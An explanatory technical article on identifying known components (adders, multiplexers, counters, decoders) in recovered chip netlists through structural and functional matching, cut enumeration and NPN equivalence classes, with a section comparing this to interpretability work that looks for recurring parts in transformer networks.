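# Matching netlist subcircuits against libraries of known components, and trying the same on neural networks

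## Netlists, standard components and the parts of a transformer

A netlist is a list of the logic gates and storage elements in a digital chip and the wires that join them. Designers produce one before manufacturing. Analysts can also recover one from a finished chip by dissolving the package, stripping and photographing the layers underneath, and tracing the wiring in the images. The recovered version has no names, comments or module boundaries. Library matching restores some of this information by comparing small pieces of the netlist with a stock of known components, such as adders and multiplexers. People who study neural networks face a similar problem, since a trained network is also a very large arrangement of simple operations without labels. Some have started to search trained networks for parts they already know from other networks.

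### From a written design to a mass of gates

A logic gate computes a fixed function of a few bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, an XOR gate when an odd number are, and a NOT gate inverts its single input. A flip-flop stores one bit and replaces it with the value at its input at each tick of the chip's clock. A circuit made only of gates, without loops, is combinational, meaning its outputs depend only on its present inputs. A circuit with flip-flops is sequential, because its outputs also depend on the bits it has stored.

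*Candidate Subcircuit Enumeration for Module Identification in Digital Circuits* (White, 2000) sorts descriptions of a circuit into four levels: transistors, gates, register-level modules such as adders and counters, and processors and memories. Components at each level are built from those at the level before. Design proceeds in the opposite direction, from higher levels to lower ones. An engineer writes something like "if the control bit is 1, output a plus b, otherwise a minus b" in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, and a synthesis program turns the text into gates. During technology mapping, the program expresses the logic using the cells that a particular factory offers.

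Synthesis programs optimise for area, speed and power, not readability. They delete gates whose output is unused, share gates between neighbouring modules and rewrite expressions into forms that are smaller, faster or use less power. Engineers often call the result a "sea of gates". *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, uses the phrase to describe both the size of the result and its tangled structure.

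The literature disagrees on how much of the original structure survives synthesis. White expected much of it to survive because engineers build large modules out of smaller ones, which should leave clusters of gates with a recognisable function. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, write that a synthesised netlist "lacks any form of regular structure". That seems too strong, since they also observe that circuits operating on whole numbers are easy to find because their patterns repeat. Synthesis reliably destroys the textbook wiring of each module, but the repetition from one bit to the next often remains.

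### Who does this and why

Most of the people who pay for this work have a chip but no design files they can trust. A modern chip passes through many companies before delivery, and any of them could add a hardware Trojan, which is malicious logic that typically stays inactive until a rare input triggers it. Some detection methods compare a suspect chip's power use or timing with those of a known good chip. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, point out that there may be no known good chip, for instance when the factory itself is under suspicion. An analyst can look for Trojans in the netlist without one. Reading the netlist can also show whether a competitor has copied a protected design. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on netlist analysis through a programme named IRIS.

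Around 2000, a more practical motive was keeping old military equipment working. The factories that made its chips had closed, and the US Air Force needed replacements that behaved the same way. White puts the cost of one replacement at $10,000 to $30,000, mainly because engineers had to recover the design by hand from incomplete documents.

US law has explicitly allowed reverse engineering of commercial chips for educational purposes since 1984. But the equipment for preparing and imaging samples can cost millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues find that practical use is concentrated in government agencies, defence contractors and a few specialised firms. They add that attackers can use the same techniques to extract secrets from a design.

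### The components

In the formulas below, letters side by side stand for AND, ∨ for OR, ¬ for NOT and ⊕ for XOR. Several examples come from ISCAS-85 and ISCAS-89, two public collections of test circuits. Researchers had only gate-level descriptions of some of these circuits until Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes, in *ISCAS High-Level Models*, worked out what the blocks inside them do.

A half adder adds two bits a and b. Its sum is a ⊕ b and its carry is ab. A full adder also takes in a carry c from the column to the right:

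sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = ab ∨ bc ∨ ca

The sum is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two are, so engineers call the two functions XOR3 and MAJ3 (for majority). Connecting the carry output of each full adder to the carry input of the next makes a ripple-carry adder, which can be built for numbers of any width. Faster designs compute the carries differently but produce the same sums.

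The full adder also shows how synthesis can hide a standard component. Suppose the design adds a constant to a number. Where a bit of the constant is 0, b is 0, so the sum and carry simplify to a ⊕ c and ac, which is a half adder. Where the bit is 1, they simplify to ¬(a ⊕ c) and a ∨ c. The chip still adds correctly, but an analyst who searches it for majority functions will find none.

A 2:1 multiplexer uses a select bit s to select one of two data bits, a and b. Its output is sa ∨ ¬sb, which equals a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. One select wire usually drives a row of multiplexers, one for each bit of a word.

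An equality comparator checks two words X and Y bit by bit. Its output is the AND, over all positions i, of ¬(xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ). A magnitude comparator decides which number is larger, and designers often build it from an adder. Hansen and colleagues' page *c2670 Benchmark Circuit* describes a 12-bit comparator that inverts every bit of X, adds Y and uses only the final carry. For n-bit numbers, inverting X gives 2ⁿ − 1 − X, so the total is 2ⁿ − 1 + (Y − X). This reaches 2ⁿ, and produces a carry, exactly when Y is greater than X. With four bits, X = 5 and Y = 9 give 10 + 9 = 19, which is at least 16 and so produces a carry, while X = Y = 9 gives 6 + 9 = 15, which does not. Since the sum bits are unused, a synthesis program can delete them, leaving only the carry chain for the analyst to see.

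A counter is the simplest sequential component on the list. It holds a number in flip-flops and adds 1 at each clock tick. The lowest bit flips every time, and bit i flips when all the bits below it are 1:

next qᵢ = qᵢ ⊕ (q₀q₁…qᵢ₋₁)

Real counters have extra controls. In *ISCAS-89 s344/s349 4x4 Add-Shift Multiplier*, Hansen and colleagues describe a multiplier of about 175 gates that contains a 3-bit counter running from 0 to 5. At 0 the circuit loads an operand, from 1 to 4 it adds and shifts, and at 5 it signals that the product is ready and holds the count. The textbook rule for a counter covers only the behaviour from 1 to 4.

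An array multiplier does long multiplication all at once. One AND gate computes each product aᵢbⱼ, which has weight 2ⁱ⁺ʲ, and a grid of half and full adders sums the columns. *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier*, also by the Michigan team, resolves 2,406 gates into 240 adder cells in a 15 by 16 grid. The grid has 15 rows because summing 16 rows of partial products takes 15 additions. The example is less impressive as detection than it looks, because everyone already knew the circuit was a multiplier.

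All of these belong to the datapath, the part of a chip that moves and transforms numbers. The control logic that directs the datapath is specific to each design, so a catalogue is much less useful there.

### From hand analysis to algorithms

Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes published their method in 1999. Azriel and colleagues describe it as a set of intuitive, mostly manual techniques. The three looked for standard parts from manufacturers' databooks, searched for further copies of blocks they had identified, and followed shared control wires and buses outwards from blocks they understood. They also used signal names where the files still had them. The work took patience and some knowledge of how designers think. For example, *High-Level Model of c3540* identifies 1,669 gates as an 8-bit arithmetic unit that can also add decimal digits. To do this, the unit adds 6 to both digits of one operand,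 then subtracts 6 from each digit of the result that produced no carry. An analyst who did not know that trick could take a long time to work out what the extra adders were for. Hand analysis was enough for circuits of this size, but not feasible for chips with millions of gates.

A second group, at Argonne National Laboratory and Michigan State University, tried to make the search systematic. *Understanding integrated circuits* (Chisholm, Eckmann and colleagues, 1999) is a tutorial on getting from gates to modules. The Defense Department funded related work by Doom, White and colleagues (1998), who named the task the module identification problem in *Identification of Functional Components in Combinational Circuits* and split it into two steps. The first is to list every cluster of gates that might be a component, and the second is to prove whether each cluster's function equals that of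 a library entry.

Comparing circuits by function was a real change from earlier programs such as SubGemini, which compared wiring diagrams. Comparing wiring is fast and works well for recognising gates among transistors. But one designer may build a two-bit adder from NAND gates and another from XOR and AND gates. A program that compares wiring needs a separate library entry for each version, while one that compares functions needs only one entry for both.

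The first half took a lot of computation. An 8-gate one-bit adder contains 114 distinct connected groups of gates, a 15-gate two-bit adder 3,408, and a 22-gate three-bit adder 98,922. White reduced the number by keeping only groups in which every gate has either all of its inputs inside the group or none, which leaves 18 of the 114. The team's program found both one-bit adders inside the two-bit circuit in half a second. However, the method only applied to circuits that had not been optimised, and according to the 1998 report, no approach to optimised circuits then looked promising. This is a serious limitation, because almost every commercial chip has been optimised.

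Tools that analyse a whole unlabelled netlist without human guidance appeared in the 2010s. Subramanyan and colleagues developed one of them, and they describe their search for repeated one-bit functions as a generalisation of Hansen's search for repeated blocks. More recent work increasingly uses graph theory and machine learning, according to *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026).

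### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that in large models has thousands of entries. This vector, called the residual stream, begins as a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Because the layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers. A last matrix converts that sum into a score for every possible next token.

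Layers contain two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Write xᵢ for the vector at the current position i and xⱼ for the vector at position j, which is i itself or an earlier one. A head has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), and it first computes a score for each j:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √k

Here k is the head's internal width. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, put a weight of about 0.79 on the first position and a little over 0.10 on each of the others. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

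Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, sets which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, sets what it copies from them. (This leaves out normalisation and the position encoding in many recent models, which inserts a rotation into the QK product.) The products matter when comparing heads, because two heads can have quite different query and key matrices but the same QK matrix, much as two adders can compute the same function with different gates.

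The other kind of part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a part of a network matters for some behaviour. They replace the part's output with zero, its average output over many texts, or its output on a different text, and measure how the network's predictions change. The choice of replacement affects the result, since the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that part in normal use. A large change means that the prediction depended on the part, but does not show what the part computes. A small change is only weak evidence that the part does not matter,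 because other parts sometimes make up for the loss. Forcing one wire of a simulated chip to 0 gives an engineer about the same amount of information.

Researchers call this work reverse engineering because they can inspect every part of the finished artefact but lack an explanation of it. The explanation is missing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. The survey traces the modern programme to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020, which treated networks as compositions of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. In related work in the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite state machines, a standard form of control logic in chips, from small recurrent networks.

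The analogy is weak in ways that affect library matching. An analyst knows to look for adders in a chip because designers put them there, but training builds a network without any list of components. A gate also has its own wires and an exact truth table, whereas attention heads and MLPs read and write continuous values in one shared stream, so a match will nearly always be approximate. The usefulness of a library for networks depends on how often separately trained networks develop the same parts. The best-known candidate for a library entry is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

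## Choosing the library and cleaning the netlist

Before searching a netlist, an analyst has to decide which components to look for, and whether to recognise them by their wiring or by what they compute. *Identifying High-Level Components in Combinational Circuits* (Doom, White and colleagues, 1998) uses the terms "syntactic" and "semantic" matching for these two approaches. Later authors mostly call them "structural" and "functional".

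### Matching by wiring

A structural matcher treats the circuit as a graph and looks for copies of a smaller graph, the pattern, inside it. This problem is known as subgraph isomorphism. The classic program is *SubGemini*, by Ohlrich, Ebeling and colleagues at the University of Washington. It represents every transistor and every wire as a node, and labels each transistor with its type and each wire with the number of devices connected to it. It then repeatedly updates each node's label using the labels of its neighbours, so that each label describes a progressively wider neighbourhood. Wires at the edge of the pattern also connect to other devices in the full chip, so the program stops using any label that depends on them. Eventually it picks a pattern node whose label is still usable and is rare in the chip. Every chip node with that label is a candidate, and the program tries to match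 the rest of the pattern starting from each one.

No known method solves subgraph isomorphism quickly in every case, but real circuits are varied enough that SubGemini's running time grows roughly in proportion to their size. On an early-1990s workstation, it found all 16,000 cells in a memory array of 96,000 transistors in just under four minutes. In another test, it took 47 seconds to find the one cell in which a transistor's type had been changed.

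The errors come from comparing only the arrangement. SubGemini misses a NAND gate (an AND with its output inverted) if the chip ties the gate's two inputs together, because the pattern has two separate input wires. It also finds an inverter inside every NAND gate, unless the user marks the power and ground wires as special.

### One multiplexer, two circuits

The usual formula for a 2:1 multiplexer, sa ∨ ¬sb, translates directly into four gates: a NOT, two ANDs and an OR. Three gates can do the same job:

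b ⊕ s(a ⊕ b)

When s is 0, the AND outputs 0 and b passes through unchanged. When s is 1, the result is b ⊕ a ⊕ b, which equals a.

| s | a | b | sa | ¬sb | AND-OR output | a ⊕ b | s(a ⊕ b) | XOR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **1** |
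| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **1** |

A structural search for the AND-OR circuit cannot find the XOR circuit, which contains no NOT and no OR. Adding the XOR circuit to the library fixes only that case. Four NAND gates also make a multiplexer, with one NAND's inputs tied together as the inverter, and that version needs a third entry. A functional matcher computes the output column, 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, which is the same for all three circuits, so one entry is enough. The matcher also needs a set of wires to treat as inputs, which comes from cuts.

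Each extra input doubles the number of rows in a truth table, so a six-input function has 64 rows and a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion. Mosbeck (2020), in *Subcircuit Pattern Matching in Digital Designs*, finds that functional methods may need exhaustive simulation in the worst case. A common compromise is to match small pieces by function and then assemble them by following the wiring. Subramanyan and colleagues do this with bitslices of at most six inputs, which covers most common bitslices.

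Structural matching is still a good choice wherever the wiring repeats. The clearest case is turning transistors into gates, since every copy of a factory's NAND cell has the same transistors in the same arrangement. Karadağ and colleagues find that subgraph matching remains common for this step. Structural matching can also narrow a search. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) analysed an FPGA (a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture) from the iPhone 7. This FPGA has dedicated carry gates, which synthesis tools chain together in much the same way for every adder and counter. The team found the chains by their wiring, then used a solver to check what each one computed.

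Mosbeck lets parts of a structural entry repeat, to make the entries more flexible. The entry for a counter is a constant feeding an adder, followed by any number of multiplexers and then a register whose output returns to the adder. This entry matches the read and write pointers in a small memory queue, whatever their width. But the search runs on a design synthesised from its source code only to the register level, where an adder is still a single node, so someone starting from a recovered netlist would have to find the adders first.

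### Entries with blanks in them

A truth table suits a component that performs one function, but many larger blocks perform several, depending on their side inputs. For these blocks, Subramanyan and colleagues use a reference circuit as the library entry and check whether some setting of the side inputs makes the unknown block match the reference for every value of the data. They identified the arithmetic unit of an 8051 microcontroller this way. No single bitslice describes that unit because it adds, subtracts, rotates and negates under different settings.

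Even this can be too rigid. *Template-based circuit understanding*, by Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, describes a 22-bit counter that wraps round to zero after 3,145,728 steps (2²⁰ + 2²¹). Its designer could write it in fewer than ten lines of code, but nobody would think to put a counter with that limit in a library. The paper uses templates instead. The analyst specifies which wires probably form words and which operations the block may perform, and a solver finds the order of the wires and the control setting for each operation. Because the analyst has to supply a reasonable guess, templates are more useful for confirming a suspicion about a block than for searching a whole chip without one.

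Counters also show how one entry can cover a whole family of circuits. Real counters usually have a reset r, an enable e and a set signal s that forces the bits to 1. The rule of Subramanyan and colleagues for the next value of bit i simplifies to

next qᵢ = s ∨ ¬r(qᵢ ⊕ e q₀q₁…qᵢ₋₁)

With s and r at 0 and e at 1, this is the textbook counter. If e is 0 instead, the count stays the same. The entry does not specify the logic that drives r, e and s, which can be arbitrarily complicated as long as all the bits share it.

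For decoders, the team proves a property instead of comparing against a reference circuit. A decoder takes a binary number and sets the one corresponding output wire to 1. The program collects outputs that depend on the same inputs, then checks that each output can be 1 and that no two can be 1 together. The test works for any width and any order of wires. It is also rather loose. The pair of outputs ab and ¬a¬b passes, although a full two-bit decoder has four outputs. This is probably an advantage here, because synthesis deletes unused outputs.

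### Which components repay the effort

Subramanyan and colleagues restrict their library to datapath circuits for three reasons. The datapath contains most of the gates in processor-like chips. Its circuits are regular, so one small library entry can match at every bit of a word. And a Trojan triggered by a rare sequence of inputs probably needs counters, decoders or multiplexers to detect the sequence and respond. When they hid a kill switch in the 8051 that fired after five XOR instructions in a row, the program reported an extra counter, which counted those instructions.

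Control logic has much less to match. A state machine steps through whatever sequence its designer needed, so its gates rarely resemble another state machine's, and they do not repeat from bit to bit. Control logic is also difficult to separate from the rest of the chip. Some methods assume that each state machine forms its own small loop of gates, but Klix and colleagues found 55 groups of gates connected in loops in the iPhone chip. Of these, 48 had three gates or fewer, and one had more than 5,000, most of the chip. They separated the control logic by hand but still could not always tell where one state machine ended and another began.

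Within the datapath, how useful a library entry is depends on the chip. Multiplexers accounted for 1,217 gates in the iPhone chip and arithmetic for 692. On six other designs, Klix and colleagues could verify between 1% and 91% of the combinational gates as arithmetic, with high shares in signal-processing designs and low shares in processors. Subramanyan and colleagues wrote an entry for population counters, which count the 1s in a word. It worked on circuits they had built to test it, but none of their real designs contained a population counter.

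An entry can also be too small to be informative. The carry output of a half adder is ab, so an entry for it would match every AND gate in the chip. Very large entries are too specific, since arithmetic units differ from one processor to the next in their operations, widths and control codes. Subramanyan and colleagues could write an entry for the 8051's arithmetic unit only because its instruction set is public. After learning from a datasheet that a chip had a display controller, they also wrote a special search for the circuit that reads the display's frame buffer, and found a structure of more than 12,000 gates. When a datasheet is available, a few entries written for that chip may well be more useful than another dozen general ones.

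### Removing gates that compute nothing

The chip with the display controller was a large commercial system-on-chip, which combined several processors or other subsystems ("cores") on one piece of silicon. It had 375,090 combinational elements and 34,318 latches, which are storage elements like flip-flops. Many of the combinational elements did not affect the chip's logic. Buffers repeat their input to strengthen a signal, delay elements pass it on slightly later, and two inverters in a row cancel out. Subramanyan and colleagues presume that the designers added these elements for electrical reasons.

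These elements cause duplicate matches, because the wires before and after a buffer always carry the same value. Suppose a multiplexer has one buffer on each of its three inputs and one on its output. The matcher can draw the boundary on either side of each buffer, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the same multiplexer, all with the correct truth table. Each version takes time to process, and a later step has to choose between them. Removing the buffers, delays, paired inverters and a few other redundant gates left 168,730 combinational elements in the chip's netlist, a reduction of 55%. The logic stays the same, but an analyst who suspects tampering with a chip's timing would want to keep the original netlist too, since the delays could be evidence.

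FPGA netlists need different cleaning because their logic sits in lookup tables, small memories that each store the truth table of a function. In the iPhone chip, a table can hold any function of four inputs, so one table may contain a multiplexer merged with the gates around it. Klix and colleagues broke the complicated tables into simpler pieces, which yielded 1,619 multiplexers. They also removed 594 buffers and 353 duplicate gates. Synthesis copies a gate that has to drive many others, and the copies hide that two parts of the circuit share a control signal. The cleaned netlist was much easier to search, although it had grown from 5,046 gates to 5,496.

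Taking lookup tables apart like this does not scale to the six-input tables of bigger FPGAs. For those, the team runs the logic through a synthesis program a second time, allowing only simple gates and multiplexers. They set the program to minimise area and give the multiplexer an artificially small area, so the program uses multiplexers wherever it can. A solver can check that the new circuit computes the same functions as the old one, but there is no way to check that the multiplexers are the ones the designer wrote. The team therefore judges the clean-up by how well the later steps work.

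None of this repairs errors made while recovering the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues note that almost every published algorithm assumes an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for chips recovered from photographs. Even the iPhone netlist, which came from a configuration file rather than photographs, had 36 wires with a missing source or destination. Klix and colleagues fixed them by hand once they understood the surrounding circuits.

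### Splitting a large chip

Subramanyan and colleagues found that even after the clean-up, the system-on-chip was so big that the programs for detecting counters and shift registers timed out on the whole design. A counter could be any set of latches with the right connections among them, so the work of searching can grow much faster than the chip does. These components were still worth finding, because they have few gates but reveal a lot about what a circuit is for.

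The datasheet listed seven cores, and the chip had a separate reset input for each. The team used these inputs to divide the netlist:

1. For each latch, trace back through the gates that feed it, and mark the latch with every reset input found on the way.
2. For each reset input, collect the latches that carry its mark.
3. Add all the gates that feed those latches. The result is one core.

The cores were almost completely separate. Only 176 gates, about 0.1%, belonged to more than one core, and the team left those for a human to assign. About 5% belonged to none, and these were probably the interconnect that carries data between cores, which the datasheet mentioned. With the chip divided this way, the whole analysis took slightly over two hours on a mid-range server.

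The trick wouldn't work on a chip where one reset signal cleared every core, because all the latches would carry the same mark and the netlist would stay in one piece. Karadağ and colleagues list more general methods, which rely on gates being more densely connected within a module than between modules, or on related gates sitting close together on the silicon. Those are statistical tendencies, so these methods can put a boundary in the wrong place and cut a component in half, and then neither half matches anything in the library. A reset line is better evidence of a boundary because a designer chose which latches it should clear.

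## Listing small subcircuits and recognising their functions

A functional matcher needs a set of wires to treat as inputs, but the netlist does not mark which wires the designer intended. The usual solution is to go through the gates one at a time, list every small set of wires that determines the gate's output, and compute a truth table for each set.

### Cuts

A cut of a gate is a set of wires that blocks every path from the circuit's inputs to that gate, so the values on those wires determine its output. Flip-flop outputs count as circuit inputs here, so every cut stays within one stretch of combinational logic. A k-feasible cut has at most k wires and does not contain a smaller cut. The gate's own output wire is also a cut, called the trivial cut.

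Chatterjee, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Factor Cuts*, define the k-feasible cuts of a gate g with inputs g₁ and g₂ by a recursion:

Φ(g) = {{g}} ∪ {u ∪ v : u in Φ(g₁), v in Φ(g₂), u ∪ v has at most k wires}

A circuit input has only its trivial cut. The program starts from these inputs and works towards the outputs, so it always has the cuts of a gate's inputs before it reaches the gate. At each gate it takes these steps:

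1. Combine every cut of one input with every cut of the other. (A gate with three inputs takes one cut from each.)
2. Discard any combination with more than k wires.
3. Discard any combination that contains another cut of the same gate.
4. Add the trivial cut.

Discarding a set that is too large is safe because combining sets never makes them smaller. Such a set can only lead to sets that are too large at later gates. Discarding a set that contains a smaller cut is also safe, because the smaller cut already determines the output.

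Engineers developed this technique for technology mapping. A lookup table in an FPGA can hold any function of its k inputs, so each k-feasible cut of a gate is one way to fit that gate, and the gates between it and the cut, into a single table. *Cut Ranking and Pruning* (Cong, Wu and Ding, 1999) applied cuts to FPGA mapping. Each of a factory's standard cells computes a fixed function, so a program that maps to them also has to check whether any cell computes the function of the cut, which is called Boolean matching. Subramanyan and colleagues used both the cuts and the matching in reverse engineering, to find pieces of a design among the cells.

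### A full adder made of nine NAND gates

A full adder can be built from NAND gates alone. In the version below, n4 equals a ⊕ b. The table lists the nontrivial cuts for the gates that lead to the carry output, with k = 3.

| Gate | Inputs | 3-feasible cuts |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | a, b | {a, b} |
| n2 | a, n1 | {a, n1}, {a, b} |
| n3 | b, n1 | {b, n1}, {a, b} |
| n4 | n2, n3 | {n2, n3}, {b, n1, n2}, {a, n1, n3}, {a, b} |
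| n5 | n4, c | {c, n4}, {c, n2, n3}, {a, b, c} |
| carry | n1, n5 | {n1, n5}, {c, n1, n4}, {a, b, n5}, {a, b, c} |

The program discards combinations for both reasons in this example. Each input of n4 has three cuts, counting the trivial one, so there are nine combinations. The program drops five of them because they consist of {a, b} plus an extra wire. At n5, it drops {b, c, n1, n2} and {a, c, n1, n3} because four wires are too many.

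The carry gate takes its inputs from n1, which has two cuts, and n5, which has four. The eight combinations are:

| | {n5} | {c, n4} | {c, n2, n3} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{n1}** | {n1, n5} | {c, n1, n4} | too large | too large |
| **{a, b}** | {a, b, n5} | too large | too large | {a, b, c} |

The cut {a, b, c} survives because {a, b} and {a, b, c} overlap, so their union still has only three wires. This is the cut the analyst needs, since its wires are the adder's real inputs. To get its truth table, the program sets a, b and c to each of the eight combinations and works out the gates in order:

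| a | b | c | n1 | n4 | n5 | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |

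The carry column, read from the bottom row up, is 11101000, or E8 in hexadecimal. This number identifies the majority function, MAJ3, because no other function of a, b and c has it.

Three more gates produce the sum output: n6 = NAND(n4, n5), n7 = NAND(c, n5) and sum = NAND(n6, n7). The sum output has seven 3-feasible cuts, counting the trivial one. One is again {a, b, c}, and its truth table is 10010110 (hexadecimal 96), which matches XOR3.

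The nine gates have 32 nontrivial cuts in total. One has the truth table E8 and another has 96. The other 30 give simpler functions, such as the XOR of two wires, or fragments like ¬n1 ∨ c·n4, which is the carry written in terms of the cut {c, n1, n4}.

### How large a cut can be

Subramanyan and colleagues enumerate all 6-feasible cuts and find an average of 15 to 35 per gate. At that rate, the cleaned netlist of their system-on-chip would have between 2.5 and 6 million cuts. This is manageable because a six-input truth table fits in a 64-bit integer.

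A full adder and a 2:1 multiplexer each have three inputs, so they fit within the six-input limit. A 4:1 multiplexer just fits, with four data inputs and two select inputs, but an 8:1 multiplexer has 11 inputs and does not. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, a shorter account of the same method by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, gives this as one of the two main limitations of matching bitslices. The other is that some circuits have no clean pattern of connections from slice to slice.

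Raising the limit takes much more computation, since the number of cuts with k wires can grow as the k-th power of the number of gates. Chatterjee and colleagues measured the growth on a set of test circuits that included the 16-by-16 multiplier from ISCAS-85. With k at 6, the multiplier had 279,197 cuts, about 118 per node, and listing them took 0.82 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. With k at 9, the program found more than 3.2 million cuts in 126 seconds. This was an undercount, because the team had capped the number of cuts at 2,000 per node and 44% of the multiplier's nodes exceeded the cap.

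One method lists only some of the cuts and derives the others when needed, much as one can write ab + ac as a(b + c). The program keeps a set of "global" cuts and a set of "local" cuts that stay within a small tree of gates. It derives further cuts by replacing a wire in a global cut with a local cut of the gate that drives that wire. One version can still produce every cut, and with k at 6 it took about half as long as listing them all. A cruder version, with k at 9, took about 8% as long as listing every cut, but it cannot produce some cuts.

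The cruder version is a good trade-off for technology mapping, which only needs a good cut for each gate. It suits reverse engineering less well, because an analyst needs the particular cut whose wires are the component's real inputs, and a program that skips that cut will probably miss the component.

### When two truth tables describe the same component

A truth table depends on the order of the inputs, which the netlist does not specify. A 2:1 multiplexer has the truth table CA when its inputs are ordered s, a, b, and E4 when they are ordered a, b, s. A program that compared these numbers directly would treat the same multiplexer as two different components.

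Boolean matching removes such differences. Two functions are equivalent under reordering, or P-equivalent, if rearranging the inputs of one can turn it into the other. Subramanyan and colleagues use this definition, so they group a gate that computes ab ∨ c with one that computes bc ∨ a. NPN (negation, permutation, negation) equivalence is looser because it also allows inverting the output and any of the inputs.

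The inputs of an n-input function can be ordered in n! ways and inverted in 2ⁿ ways, and the output can be inverted or left as it is. Benini and De Micheli write in *A Survey of Boolean Matching Techniques for Library Binding* that the simplest way to test whether two functions match is to try all n! · 2ⁿ⁺¹ transformations and compare the results. For three inputs, there are 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 transformations.

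There are 256 functions of three inputs, one for each way of filling the eight rows of a truth table, and they fall into 14 NPN classes. The majority function's class has eight members: E8, D4, B2, 8E, 71, 4D, 2B and 17. Reordering the inputs doesn't change the function, but the eight ways of choosing which inputs to invert give eight different functions. Inverting the output adds no more, because it has the same effect as inverting all three inputs. XOR3 is more symmetrical, and its class contains only 96 and 69, because inverting any one input just inverts the output.

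The numbers grow quickly with more inputs. The counts of NPN classes below come from Sloane's *Number of NPN-equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n or fewer variables*, and the counts for reordering alone come from *Number of equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n variables*. Both are entries in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Inputs | Functions | Classes under reordering | NPN transformations | NPN classes |
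|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 80 | 96 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,984 | 768 | 222 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 37,333,248 | 7,680 | 616,126 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 92,160 | about 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

Each extra input squares the number of functions but multiplies the number of transformations by only about ten, so the number of NPN classes still grows very quickly. An early matcher by Mailhot and De Micheli stored a graph with one node for every NPN class. It stopped at four inputs, which Benini and De Micheli attribute to the jump from 222 classes at four inputs to 616,126 at five. A computer today can easily handle the larger number, and Filmus's *NPN equivalence classes of Boolean functions* lists every class for up to five inputs. A complete table for six inputs would need about 200 trillion entries.

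Library matching can avoid the complete table because it only needs the classes of the functions in the library, and a six-input function has at most 92,160 variants. For small components, the list of variants is short. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) looks for adders inside multipliers using a stored list of every truth table NPN-equivalent to an XOR or a majority, which has ten entries for the three-input versions.

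### Canonical forms and signatures

For larger libraries, the program instead picks one member of each class, called the canonical form, to represent the whole class. This could be the smallest number in the class, which is 17 for MAJ3 and 69 for XOR3. The program converts each library entry to its canonical form once and stores the result in a hash table. It then converts each cut's truth table in the same way and looks it up, so lookup time does not depend on the size of the library. Benini and De Micheli credit Burch and Long with a canonical form for functions whose inputs may be inverted, which a program can compute without trying every combination of inversions.

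*Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) uses canonical forms under reordering to identify arithmetic in Xilinx FPGAs. It doesn't need to enumerate cuts, because the FPGA's dedicated carry gates show where to look. The program traces back from the input pins of each carry gate until it reaches flip-flops, memory, chip inputs or other carry gates. If it finds fewer than six wires, it computes the function at the pin, converts it to canonical form and looks it up in the library. The library entry for an adder is an XOR at one pin and a plain wire at another.

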